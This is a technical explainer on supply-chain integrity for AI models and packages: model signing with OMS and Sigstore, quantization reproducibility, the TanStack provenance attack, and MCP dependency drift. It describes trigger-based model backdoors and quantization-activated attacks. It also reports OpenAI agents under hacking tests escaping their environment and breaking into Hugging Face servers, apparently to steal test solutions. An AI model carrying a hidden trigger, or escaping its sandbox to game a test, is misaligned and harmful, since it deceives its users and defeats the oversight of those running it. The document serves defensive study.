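The signature on the statement is still valid, because nobody changed the statement. But verification fails because the manifest that the verifier builds from the disk differs from the signed one. Any one of the three changes would cause this failure. So would renaming a file, since that looks like one missing file and one new one.

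The added file matters because some programs run Python code they find in a model's folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which uses OMS for written agent instructions, also says that strict verification should fail if someone adds unsigned files. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the reference program later gained an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. With this option, the verifier would accept `helper.py` but still reject the other two changes.

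Harmless differences can also make verification fail. Publishers often store large weight files with Git LFS, an add-on that leaves a short placeholder in the folder until the user downloads the real file. The placeholder's hash differs from that of the weights, so IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to download the real files before verifying and make sure the folder has no other changes.

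#### Files outside the signature

The reference program ignores Git's own files by default, and a signer can exclude others, such as `README.md`. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* advises users to apply the same settings when they sign and verify, though the verifier can detect the settings automatically, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*. The company should still check which files a publisher excluded. Excluding a README does little harm, but excluding the chat template would allow the attack described above.

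The developer ralphbean (2025) proposed excluding signature and attestation files from a model's signature by default. Testers could then add signed results to the model's folder without invalidating the publisher's signature. An attacker could also add files with the excluded names, but this is a problem only if a program loads them.

### The choice of key

OMS works with several kinds of keys and certificates. They differ in what the publisher has to protect and what the company needs before it can verify anything:

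| Method | The publisher protects | The company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair without a certificate | The private key | The public key |
| Self-signed certificate | The private key | That certificate |
| Certificate from a private authority | The private key, and the authority's own key | The authority's root certificate |
| Sigstore | The account used to log in | The expected account, its login provider and Sigstore's root keys |

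The reference program can also use a private key on a hardware device through PKCS#11, a standard interface for such devices, so the key never has to be in a file. StackQL objected to the signing command for MCP bundles because it required the key to be in a file.

A company with many internal models might prefer its own certificate authority, since it can put the root certificate on every machine. A publisher with thousands of unknown users has a harder task, because every user needs the right key. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models and argues that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft.

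### Sigstore step by step

With Sigstore, the publisher uses a key for one signature and then discards it. What lasts is the publisher's login identity.

1. **Login.** The signing program opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, the provider issues a short-lived token for the account, for example `models@publisher.example`.
2. **Certificate.** The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
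3. **Signature.** The program signs the statement with the private key and deletes the key.
4. **Log entry.** The program submits the signature and certificate to a public log. Sigstore adds an entry and returns evidence of the time and of the entry's place in the log.
5. **Verification.** The company's verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the log evidence. It then compares the account and login provider in the certificate with the ones the company expects.

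The certificate has expired by the time the company downloads the model, but this doesn't matter because the log evidence shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Coder's users lost their connections when a long-lived key expired, and a publisher who uses Sigstore has no such key to renew.

An automated build can sign without a person logging in. The build platform supplies the token, and the identity then identifies a particular build. For GitHub Actions, the identity includes the project, the workflow file and the branch.

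#### Why the verifier must name the signer

Anyone can open a Google account and sign a model with it. Suppose a thief alters IBM's Granite model, signs the altered folder through Sigstore and uploads both. Sigstore's authority issues a correct certificate for the thief's account, and the log contains a correct entry. IBM's instructions tell users to check that `granite.preview@ibm.com` signed the model. The result depends on whether they do:

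| Who signed the altered model | Verifier accepts any Sigstore identity | Verifier expects IBM's identity and provider |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with their own account | Passes | Fails |
| A thief with a similar address | Passes | Fails |
| A thief who took over IBM's account | Passes | Passes |

Unless the verifier specifies the expected identity, the check shows only that someone with an account signed these files. Sigstore's reference program takes both the identity and the login provider as inputs, and according to its documentation, verification has no sensible defaults. The provider matters because two providers might issue tokens for the same email address but have different rules for checking who owns it.

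Some verifiers also accept a pattern in place of an exact identity. Debian's manual page for another Sigstore verification program lists both options. Patterns are useful for build identities that change with each version, but they are easy to write too loosely. A pattern that matches `@ibm.com` anywhere in an address would also accept `thief@ibm.com.example`.

#### What the public log adds

The log addresses the case in the last row of the table. If a thief signs with IBM's account, IBM can find a signature in the log that it didn't make, but only if someone there checks. Sigstore advises model signers to watch the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a monitoring program for this.

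Google's further claim, that the log makes split-view attacks impossible and so every user gets the same model, seems too strong. In a split-view attack, the publisher or an intruder sends different files to different users. A dishonest publisher can sign two versions and send one of them only to the accounts company. Both signatures will be in the log, and the company's verifier will find the one it needs. Somebody could discover from the log that two versions exist, but the verifier doesn't search for the second.

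A company can also run a private copy of Sigstore for internal models. This keeps the names of its projects and staff out of a public log, but outsiders then can't help spot unexpected entries.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs each version with OMS, so the signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that to verify a model, the user downloads its signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs Sigstore's reference program. The user downloads the certificate from the NGC catalogue's address, where an intruder could replace it along with the model, so a careful user would save the first copy and compare later downloads with it.

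IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it might change.

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face or any other large hub. The best recent indication is a remark in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) that open model hubs rarely sign whole releases, but this is an impression of common practice rather than a survey result.

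Signing would become more common if it happened automatically. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building it into training software, so that a program signs a model whenever it saves one. Under an OpenSSF plan, model hubs would sign each model at upload under the uploader's identity, check the signature and show a "signed" label. To do this, a hub would have to become a login provider for Sigstore.

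### How long signing and verification take

The OMS announcement and the reference program's README give no timings, but computing the signature should take a tiny fraction of a second, because the program signs only the short statement. Reading and hashing the files should take up almost all of the time.

An ordinary processor core can hash about 500 MB per second with SHA-256. For the 140 GB model, this gives:

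140,000 MB ÷ 500 MB per second = 280 seconds

That is almost five minutes, for the publisher and again for everyone who verifies the model. With eight cores working on different files, it takes about 35 seconds if the disk can deliver 4 GB per second.

SHA-256 processes a file from start to finish, so the work of hashing a single huge file is harder to divide among cores. The reference program can therefore split files into pieces, called shards, and list a hash for each shard in the manifest. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, also focuses on hashing because these files are large.

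Five minutes of verification is acceptable after a download that took an hour. It is more of a problem for a service that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises, and its operators may be tempted to verify the model only once.

### Does the serving program check?

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature at upload, before deployment and each time someone uses the model. The last check depends on the serving program, which loads the weights and answers requests.

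NVIDIA's serving software, NIM, automatically verifies the files' checksums but leaves users to verify the signature. The checksums presumably come from the same catalogue as the files, so checking them mainly detects damaged downloads.

An administrator can add a signature check from outside the serving program. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, which is a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines. The add-on verifies the model in a separate step before the serving program starts, and prevents the program from starting if verification fails. An administrator has to mark the programs that need the check and could forget one. As with plugins, someone who can write to the model's disk could also change the files between the check and the load.

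The company shouldn't assume that any other serving program checks a signature file in the model's folder. It can test a program by changing one character in a copy of the chat template and starting the program with that copy. If the model answers as usual, nothing compared the file with the signed manifest.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group that works with OpenSSF on model signing, distinguishes three kinds of claims that someone can sign about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's test score. An OMS signature makes an integrity claim. OpenSSF plans to add details such as training data and hardware, but these would still be the signer's own statements.

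#### Behaviour trained in before signing

A publisher can train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally except when its input contains a trigger. The finance agent's model might read invoices correctly for months, then output a thief's account number whenever an invoice contains a certain reference code. The backdoor consists only of particular values among the 70 billion weights, and the publisher's signature covers those values like any others.

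Testing finds a backdoor only if a test includes the trigger. A trigger of eight lowercase letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible values.

Someone who can add documents to the training data, or change the weights before release, can plant a backdoor that an honest publisher then signs.

#### The model that people actually run

The signed file is often not the one in use. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people run a smaller, quantized version that stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. To make it, software divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block and stores every weight as a small whole number. With a scale of 0.1, it would store a weight of 0.48 as 5, which the serving program later converts to 0.5.

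Quantizing a model changes almost every byte, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who quantizes it is usually a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this person can sign the quantized file too, and that a dishonest one could put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file. The third party's signature does not link the file to the publisher's weights.

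A user could make that connection by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined whether this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files, the most common format for quantized models on personal computers. Two of the repositories contained no weights, which left 198.

| Question | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Could a user get the original weights and other source data? | 148 of 198 |
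| Did the model's page name the version of the quantization software? | 19 of 198 |
| Did the publisher record everything needed to repeat the process? | 0 of 198 |

The zero looks worse than it is, partly because GGUF has no field for the quantization software's build details, so no file could have met that requirement by itself. Some files were also reproducible with extra effort. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The models' pages didn't give enough information to reproduce the most common type of file. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight came out identical on one type of processor and five on another.

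One of the two settings concerns rounding. A processor can multiply two numbers, round, add a third and round again, or it can do both operations and round once at the end. With three significant digits, 1.05 × 1.05 + 0.003 gives 1.10 the first way and 1.11 the second. This difference can make the software choose a different scale for a block, which changes the file's bytes and hash. Fixing this setting made the tested platforms produce identical files, with almost no loss in the model's quality.

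Liu and Tsai also tried to use statistics to tell harmless rounding differences from tampering. This method detected changes that were numerous and scattered evenly through the file, but it missed a targeted edit. They therefore propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a record of all inputs and settings, so that others can reproduce the exact file.

A publisher can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization, an attack that Liu and Tsai attribute to an earlier study, *Mind the Gap*. Quantizing these weights correctly produces the same harmful file each time, so a perfect match between the published file and a repeated quantization does not rule out the attack.

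The simplest solution for the accounts company is to verify the publisher's signature on the original weights, quantize the weights itself and sign the result with its own key. It then doesn't need to trust a third party to do the quantizing, though it still has to trust the publisher.

#### Files that run code when opened

For years, many developers saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions to call functions, and Python runs them when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore use a malicious model file to take over a machine before anyone uses the model.

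Hugging Face developed safetensors in 2022 as an alternative and made it the default in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A safetensors file has a header, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no place for executable code.

A valid signature doesn't change this. As with a plugin, the company has to verify the signature before opening the file. Hashing the file is harmless because it only reads the bytes.

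Safetensors protects only the weight files. The same folder may also contain Python code and chat templates, which are small programs. Hugging Face's July 2026 intrusion, described below, began with a dataset that ran code through a loader and a template in its configuration. The company running the model can refuse models that need their own Python code, and run the serving program under an account with no access to the ledger.

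#### Where an answer came from

The signature covers the model's files, not its output. If the accounts company sends its requests to an outside provider, that provider may have verified a signed model and still answer with a cheaper one. The company receives only text, so it can't use the signature to confirm which model produced the answer.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four model providers offer signing related to tool calls. Anthropic, for example, signs the blocks that contain its model's reasoning so that its own service can recognise them when a customer sends them back. But only the provider can confirm where these blocks came from. A bank or auditor that wanted to check independently which model had requested a payment would need further specifications, according to the study.

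Remote attestation could link an answer to the signed files if the hardware's report included the hash of the model's manifest. OMS doesn't provide this link by itself.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's own servers. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

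Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Hugging Face also checked its container images and software packages and found them clean. The agents did obtain credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

A later technical timeline confirmed this. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. By Hugging Face's account, then, nobody altered a model file.

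That account deserves some weight because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and employed outside specialists. But the agents had more access than the five datasets suggest. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that they gained write access to some of the company's source code repositories, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. He warns that the lack of a harmful change does not prove that nobody could have made one. Users could not see the logs, so they had to rely on Hugging Face's word unless they could check their models themselves.

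### Example – a download on the wrong weekend

Suppose an intruder had been able to replace model files on the hub, and the accounts company had downloaded its model on Sunday, 12 July. The TLS connection would have worked normally, because the files really did come from Hugging Face. Whether the company could have detected the change depends on what else it had:

| What the company has | Would it detect an altered model? |
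|---|---|
| A hash from the model's page on the hub | No, the intruder can change the page |
| Hashes it recorded in May | Yes, if it wants the same version |
| A signature, and the publisher's identity from the publisher's own website | Yes |
| A signature, and the publisher's identity from the model's page | No, the intruder can sign with another account and edit the page |
| A signature that the hub made at upload | Not if the intruder controls the hub's login system |
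| No signature and no earlier hashes | No, unless the publisher supplies hashes by another route |

The fifth row concerns OpenSSF's plan for hubs. If a hub is also the login provider, an intruder in its login system can obtain Sigstore certificates in any publisher's name. The signatures would appear in the public log, so publishers who monitor it could warn users, though probably after some had already downloaded the files. A publisher who signs through a separate account before uploading doesn't have this weakness.

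As with agent cards and bundles, the intruder could also delete the signature, so the company has to reject unsigned versions of this model.

Rollback to an older release is possible here too, and the intruder could also substitute another of the publisher's signed models, because the expected identity identifies only the publisher, not the model. To detect either swap, the company has to record the hash of the manifest it approved and compare it with the hash of the manifest in every download.

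Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A thief with a publisher's upload token can upload new files under the publisher's name, but can't sign them as the publisher without the separate login or private key. If the publisher's automated build holds the upload token and can also sign, a thief who takes over the build can do both.

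## Malicious packages with valid build provenance

In May 2026, an attacker took control of an automated build at TanStack, an open-source project whose JavaScript libraries developers download from npm millions of times a week. The build could both sign and upload packages, so npm accepted the attacker's packages as TanStack's own, and each came with a genuine signed record of its build.

### What build provenance records

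A signature on the ledger plugin identifies the publisher's key or account, but not the source code used to build the plugin. The publisher may have used the public code on GitHub or an altered copy on a laptop. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package.

Suppose the publisher builds the plugin with GitHub Actions, a service that runs build instructions (workflows) on GitHub's machines, and releases it on npm. The provenance might look like this (simplified, with shortened hashes):

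```json
{
  "subject": { "name": "ledger@2.1.0",
               "digest": { "sha512": "6e0c..." } },
  "workflow": {
    "repository": "https://github.com/ledger-tools/ledger",
    "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
    "ref": "refs/heads/main"
  },
  "source": { "gitCommit": "a41f..." },
  "builder": "https://github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted"
}
```

The build signs this statement through Sigstore under the workflow's identity. After checking the signature, a verifier can compare each field with what it knows:

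| Field | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|
| `digest` | A fresh hash of the downloaded package |
| `repository` | The publisher's known project |
| `path` and `ref` | The workflow file and branch that normally produce releases |
| `gitCommit` | The exact version of the source code, which a reviewer can read |
| `builder` | The build services that the company accepts |

Anyone can get valid provenance for a hostile plugin built from their own project, so the expected values have to come from the company's trust policy, as with signed models.

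### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades build systems by how hard it is to falsify their provenance.

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists | Write false provenance |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service runs the build, and the provenance has a signature | Interfere from inside the build, or through another build |
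| Build L3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Get hostile code into the source or its dependencies |

In an article on the TanStack attack, SLSA (2026) lists three things that must be impossible at Level 3:

- One build puts false entries into a cache that another build uses. (A cache stores files, such as downloaded libraries, so that later builds can start faster.)
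- A build gets access to the build service's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build changes the environment of a later one.

npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2. This already helps against impostors, because a thief who uploads a copy of the ledger plugin under a similar name can't produce provenance from the real publisher's project.

The provenance has no field for the level. The verifier has to know which builders meet which level, so people can easily overstate the level of a package with a valid signature.

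### How TanStack's build attested hostile code

TanStack uses trusted publishing. The project registers its release workflow with npm, which then accepts a short-lived identity token from that workflow instead of a password or a stored key.

The maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), and TanStack's own report, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describe the attack in much the same way:

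1. The attacker copied TanStack's project and proposed a change to the original. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code to measure its size, and this build could write to the project's shared cache.
2. The proposed code put altered files in the cache. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, so the maintainers never merged it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change from someone else. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them.
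4. The attacker's code, now inside the release build, obtained the build's identity token and used it to upload packages to npm.

A second merge started the release workflow again, with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, the attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages to npm, 84 in total. The attacker's code had made TanStack's tests fail, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the code uploaded the packages directly.

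On a machine that installed one of these versions, the malware looked for passwords and keys. If it found npm credentials, it published infected versions of the victim's other packages. Security companies call the malware a worm because it spreads itself this way, and they named the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud".

A careful company might have accepted TanStack packages only with provenance from the right project, workflow and branch. The malicious packages would have passed:

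| Field | Value in the malicious packages | Was it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Yes |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | Yes |
| Workflow and branch | `release.yml` on `main` | Yes |

The provenance correctly identified the build in which the attacker's code ran, but it could not show that the build had loaded altered files from the cache.

Endor Labs, a software security company, blamed TanStack's settings for trusting the whole project instead of one workflow on a protected branch. But by TanStack's account, the token came from the release workflow on the main branch, so a narrower setting would have accepted it too.

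### The number of packages and their provenance

The campaign soon spread beyond TanStack. SecurityWeek's *TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath Hit in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* reports over 400 malicious versions of about 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including 65 from the automation company UiPath. VentureBeat (2026), citing the security company Mend, gives similar figures of 172 packages and 403 versions.

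VentureBeat also cites OX Security's figure of 518 million affected downloads. This is a cumulative total, presumably for all versions of these packages over a long period, so it is a poor guide to how many people installed a malicious version. TanStack's report lists the number of affected users as an open question.

*New PyPI Wave in Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Campaign*, by Apostol, reports that the security company Socket found 23 more malicious files on PyPI in a later wave aimed at both MCP developers and bioinformatics researchers. These files are versions of packages, not separate packages, and they aren't part of the 170, although some accounts say that 23 of those packages targeted MCP developers. VPNCentral's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers* also counts the 23 files separately from 37 earlier ones.

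The least accurate claim is VentureBeat's statement that every malicious version carried valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA confirms that the TanStack packages had valid provenance, but the build service did not meet Level 3. If the 84 TanStack versions were the only ones with provenance, they would make up about 21% of the 403 malicious versions. The real share may be higher, because the worm could have reached other projects' release builds. Nobody appears to have published a count, but the share can't be 100%, because at least one malicious release never went through its project's build.

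Endor Labs saw the same pattern two weeks before the TanStack case, in an attack on SAP packages.

### A release from outside the normal build

The AI company Mistral offers a Python package for programs that use its models. On 12 May, someone uploaded a malicious version, 2.4.6, to PyPI. It stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program imported it. The version was available on PyPI for roughly three hours, according to Mistral (2026).

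Mistral's GitHub project has no tag, commit or release workflow run for version 2.4.6, according to the company's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). Mistral normally releases the package through trusted publishing, but this upload bypassed that process. Mistral's investigation found that a developer's device was involved, so the attacker may have used a credential from it.

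Version 2.4.6 could not have genuine provenance from Mistral's workflow without a run of that workflow. Earlier versions probably had it, because PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub Actions creates signed attestations by default. Neither the advisory nor Mistral's report mentions attestations, so this isn't certain.

The worm also published nine malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages. They did no harm because their code referred to a file that didn't exist.

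#### Missing provenance as a warning sign

If a package has had provenance for 20 releases and the next one has none, somebody should find out why. The reason is often harmless, such as a maintainer releasing an urgent fix by hand or the project moving to another build service.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that packages with a history of provenance publish 10,000 new versions. Three of these versions are malicious. Two of the malicious versions lack provenance, as do 50 harmless ones.

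| | Malicious versions | All versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new versions | 3 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Versions that lack provenance | 2 | 52 | 3.8% |

In this example, an update without provenance is more than 100 times as likely to be an attack, but 50 of the 52 warnings are still false alarms. It makes sense to delay such an update and ask the publisher about it. A company that treated every warning as an attack would probably soon turn the warnings off.

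### A harmful change by the publisher

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. In September 2025, after fifteen clean versions, its publisher added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. If a finance agent had used the package to email payment details, the publisher would have received them.

As far as anyone knows, no intruder was involved. The publisher could have built the package from their own project in a Level 3 system, with a harmful line in the source, and the provenance would still have been valid and accurate.

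Provenance could have helped only by showing users that the package did not come from Postmark. Postmark stated that it had no connection with the package. A user who believed otherwise, and who required provenance from Postmark's own GitHub project, would have discovered the mistake before installing the first version.

### Which check would have caught each case

| Check | TanStack | Mistral's Python package | postmark-mcp |
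|---|---|---|---|
| The download matches the registry's hash | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Provenance comes from the publisher's usual workflow | Passes | Fails | Passes, if the publisher used one |
| The build run succeeded | Fails | Fails, because there was no run | Passes |
| An independent build from the same source gives the same package | Fails | Fails, because there is no source for this version | Passes, if the harmful line is in the source |
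| A reviewer compares the code with the previous version | Could find it | Could find it | Could find it |

For the TanStack attack, SLSA suggests comparing new releases with the results of their builds. Both builds failed, so an alert about packages from failed builds could have exposed the attack within minutes. But this check would have worked only because the attacker's code broke the tests. TanStack calls that luck, because a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

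In a stronger check, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines, without TanStack's cache, and compares the result with the published package. The malicious packages would have differed from the clean builds. This method works only if repeated builds normally produce identical files, and they often don't.

SLSA also has newer requirements for source code, under which a project signs evidence of who reviewed each commit. This evidence would not have exposed the TanStack packages, because the maintainers never merged the attacker's code and the release builds started from ordinary changes they had merged themselves.

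#### Would Level 3 have helped?

The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack, because the attacker depended on one build altering another's cache. This seems right for this attack, but an attacker could still use other routes, such as a malicious library that the release build downloads normally.

A company could also have refused all packages from builders below Level 3. This would have blocked the malicious TanStack versions, but also every genuine TanStack version that had only npm's built-in provenance.

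On GitHub Actions, a project can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains. According to SLSA, this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

A build that can't access the signing key may still be able to access the upload token. If the attacker's code could reach only the token, it could presumably still publish packages, but without Level 3 provenance. Users would be protected only if their software required that provenance.

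### What package managers check by default

Package managers, such as npm for JavaScript and pip for Python, download and install packages. By default, npm compares each download with the hash from the registry. The malicious packages in all three cases would pass this check, because the registry computed the hash from the file that the attacker or publisher uploaded.

npm can check provenance too, with the command `npm audit signatures`. The user has to run it separately, after installation, when an install script may already have run. It reports invalid provenance, but a package with no provenance at all doesn't cause an error.

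At the end of 2025, PyPI verified attestations when publishers uploaded them, but pip did not check provenance during installation. pnpm, an alternative to npm, had an optional `trustPolicy` setting that could reject a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions. A similar check in pip could have stopped Mistral's version 2.4.6, if the earlier versions had attestations.

GitHub, which owns npm, published a summary of its new protections up to July 2026. It does not include a check of provenance during installation. It does describe other changes that bear on these cases:

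| Change | On by default? | Effect on the cases |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 doesn't run install scripts, or install dependencies from web addresses, without approval | Yes | Blocks the way the TanStack malware started |
| Workflows that outsiders can trigger can't write to the shared cache | Yes | Blocks the second step of the TanStack attack |
| A maintainer must approve each new npm version with a second login factor | No, the project has to choose it | Stops TanStack's stolen token from releasing anything alone |
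| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a routine update | Yes | Gives researchers time to find a malicious version |

None of these would have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp from releasing the harmful version. The extra line of code ran when the agent sent an email, not during installation, and the publisher could have approved the release personally. The malicious version of Mistral's Python package also didn't need an install script, because it ran on import.

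The three-day wait depends on somebody else finding the problem first. In TanStack's case, outside researchers found it about 20 minutes after the upload. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity detected the malicious versions with an automated tool that analyses packages.

For the finance agent, the company could combine a short wait before installing updates with a provenance rule for each important package. If an update has no provenance or comes from an unexpected workflow, an administrator reviews it before the agent's machine installs it. The rule would have caught Mistral's release, and the wait would have kept the machine from installing TanStack's.

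### The case for provenance

Supporters of build provenance have three good arguments that it is still useful despite the TanStack attack, though the cases support some more strongly than others.

#### It shortens investigations

When a package turns out to be malicious, investigators can often tell quickly from its provenance whether the attacker used a maintainer's laptop, a stolen password or the build. TanStack's advisory lists the two workflow runs behind the malicious packages, and the maintainers identified the altered cache by 21:30, about two hours after the first upload.

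TanStack doesn't attribute this speed to provenance in its report, and the maintainers also had a detailed analysis from an outside researcher. But because they knew the exact runs, they could start with the logs of two builds. Without that record, they might have had to start by examining the computers of all seven people with publishing rights.

#### It exposes releases from outside the build

An attacker who steals a developer's password can upload a package but can't make the project's build service sign its provenance. Mistral's release fits this argument, because anyone who compared it with the project's workflow runs could have seen that something was wrong.

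The comparison helps only if someone makes it before the package runs. A person who installed version 2.4.6 with pip's default settings received no warning.

#### It helps to remove long-lived keys

Provenance is often used with trusted publishing, in which a build uses a token that expires soon after the release, but provenance alone doesn't remove long-lived credentials from builds. GitHub calls removing them the most important measure against these attacks.

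*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes how attackers exploited a workflow of Nx, a set of tools for building software, and extracted an npm token. Trusted publishing would have helped because there would have been no stored token to extract.

TanStack had no long-lived publishing token to steal, so the attacker took the short-lived one. That token worked only during the minutes when a release build was running, but the attacker still made 84 uploads. TanStack complains that any code in the workflow can obtain a token with publishing rights, and that nobody reviews individual releases. It has considered going back to short-lived npm tokens with manual approval. npm's optional approval step, introduced the same month, would let the project keep trusted publishing and still have a person confirm each release.

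Long-lived keys mattered more for the worm's spread. The malware searched infected machines for stored npm tokens and used them to publish more packages. Without those tokens, the worm would have had fewer ways to reach other projects, but the original TanStack packages would still have appeared on npm with valid provenance.

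## A pinned MCP server whose dependencies changed

A signature or provenance record covers one package, but an MCP server may need dozens of others to run. In November 2026, the network security company Corelight described an MCP server in its lab that was pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration.

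James Lagermann, a director at Corelight, found the changes on an administrator's workstation. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including its cryptography library, its library for JSON Web Tokens (a common format for login tokens) and the MCP software kit. In one week, the MCP servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, one of which controls the firewall. Hostile code in any of the packages would have had the same access.

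### Why the pin did not hold

Suppose the ledger plugin's publisher also offers it as an MCP server in a Python package. The package declares which other packages it needs and which versions it accepts, and those packages declare their own needs (names and numbers are invented):

```
ledger-server 2.1.0
├── mcp-kit             1.20 or later
│   └── web-client      0.27 or later
└── token-library       2.8 or later
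    └── crypto-library  42 or later
```

The company's AI application starts the server with uvx, a launcher from the software company Astral that downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration names version 2.1.0. The launcher then works as follows:

1. It looks in its cache for an environment (a folder with the server and all its packages) and uses it if there is one.
2. Otherwise it downloads `ledger-server` 2.1.0 and reads the declared dependencies.
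3. It asks PyPI which versions exist, normally picks the newest that the declarations allow, and installs them in a new environment.

Two builds a fortnight apart can therefore differ:

| Package | Build on 1 October | Build on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| `ledger-server` | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 |
| `mcp-kit` | 1.20.0 | 1.21.0 |
| `web-client` | 0.28.1 | 0.28.1 |
| `token-library` | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| `crypto-library` | 46.0.1 | 46.0.2 |

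The *Tools* page of Astral's uvx documentation describes the cached environment as disposable. If someone clears the cache, uvx builds a new environment at the next start. On Corelight's workstation, the AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from the cache. But the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. The dependencies changed version at least 23 times in five weeks, or about twice every three days, so most rebuilds would install at least one changed version.

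#### The unused lock file

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package in an environment. At least one of the servers on the workstation came from a project with a lock file, but uvx runs every tool in isolation from the tool's project, so it ignored the file and resolved roughly 60 packages from the declared dependencies.

Some of the workstation's configuration entries named a Git commit instead of a version number. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers every file in the project, including any lock file. Pinning the commit therefore guarantees that the lock file arrives unaltered, but the dependencies can still change if the launcher doesn't use the lock file.

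### Why a published package has no lock file

Python developers deliberately declare dependencies loosely, because if `ledger-server` required `crypto-library` 46.0.1 and the currency converter required 46.0.2, nobody could install both in the same environment. Lock files therefore normally stay in the project's source repository, and Python has no standard way to distribute them with a package.

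*Pre-PEP*, a proposal on the Python packaging forum, would have put a lock file inside the published package. Installers would ignore it unless the user asked, although tools such as uvx could behave differently. One of the developers of Python's package format objected that standards are very hard to remove once people use them, and that PyPI could host lock files separately. He also pointed out that locking works only for a project with its own environment, which he considered a minority of cases.

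An MCP server started with uvx belongs to this minority because uvx always runs it in a separate environment, so the usual reason for declaring dependencies loosely is weak here. But the proposer gave up on a general standard, at least for the time being, and planned to build an internal tool instead.

### What each check covers

Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* describes a pinned version as a contract to run exactly one build. That is true of the top package, but not of the packages below it:

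| Event | Version pin | Version pin and a signature on `ledger-server` | Lock file with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file of `ledger-server` 2.1.0 | Does not detect it | Detects it | Detects it if the lock file also lists `ledger-server` |
| A new version of `crypto-library` appears | Installs it at the next rebuild | Installs it at the next rebuild | Keeps the old version |
| The registry sends an altered file for `crypto-library` 46.0.1 | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Detects it |
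| `crypto-library` was already hostile when someone made the lock file | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it, and keeps the hostile version |

Signing all five packages would not have kept the set fixed either, because each publisher signs its own new releases. Every package in all 15 of Corelight's sets could have had a valid signature. Unlike the signatures, the lock file records which combination somebody chose.

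An MCP bundle avoids the problem because its hash also covers the libraries inside it, as long as the server doesn't download more when it starts.

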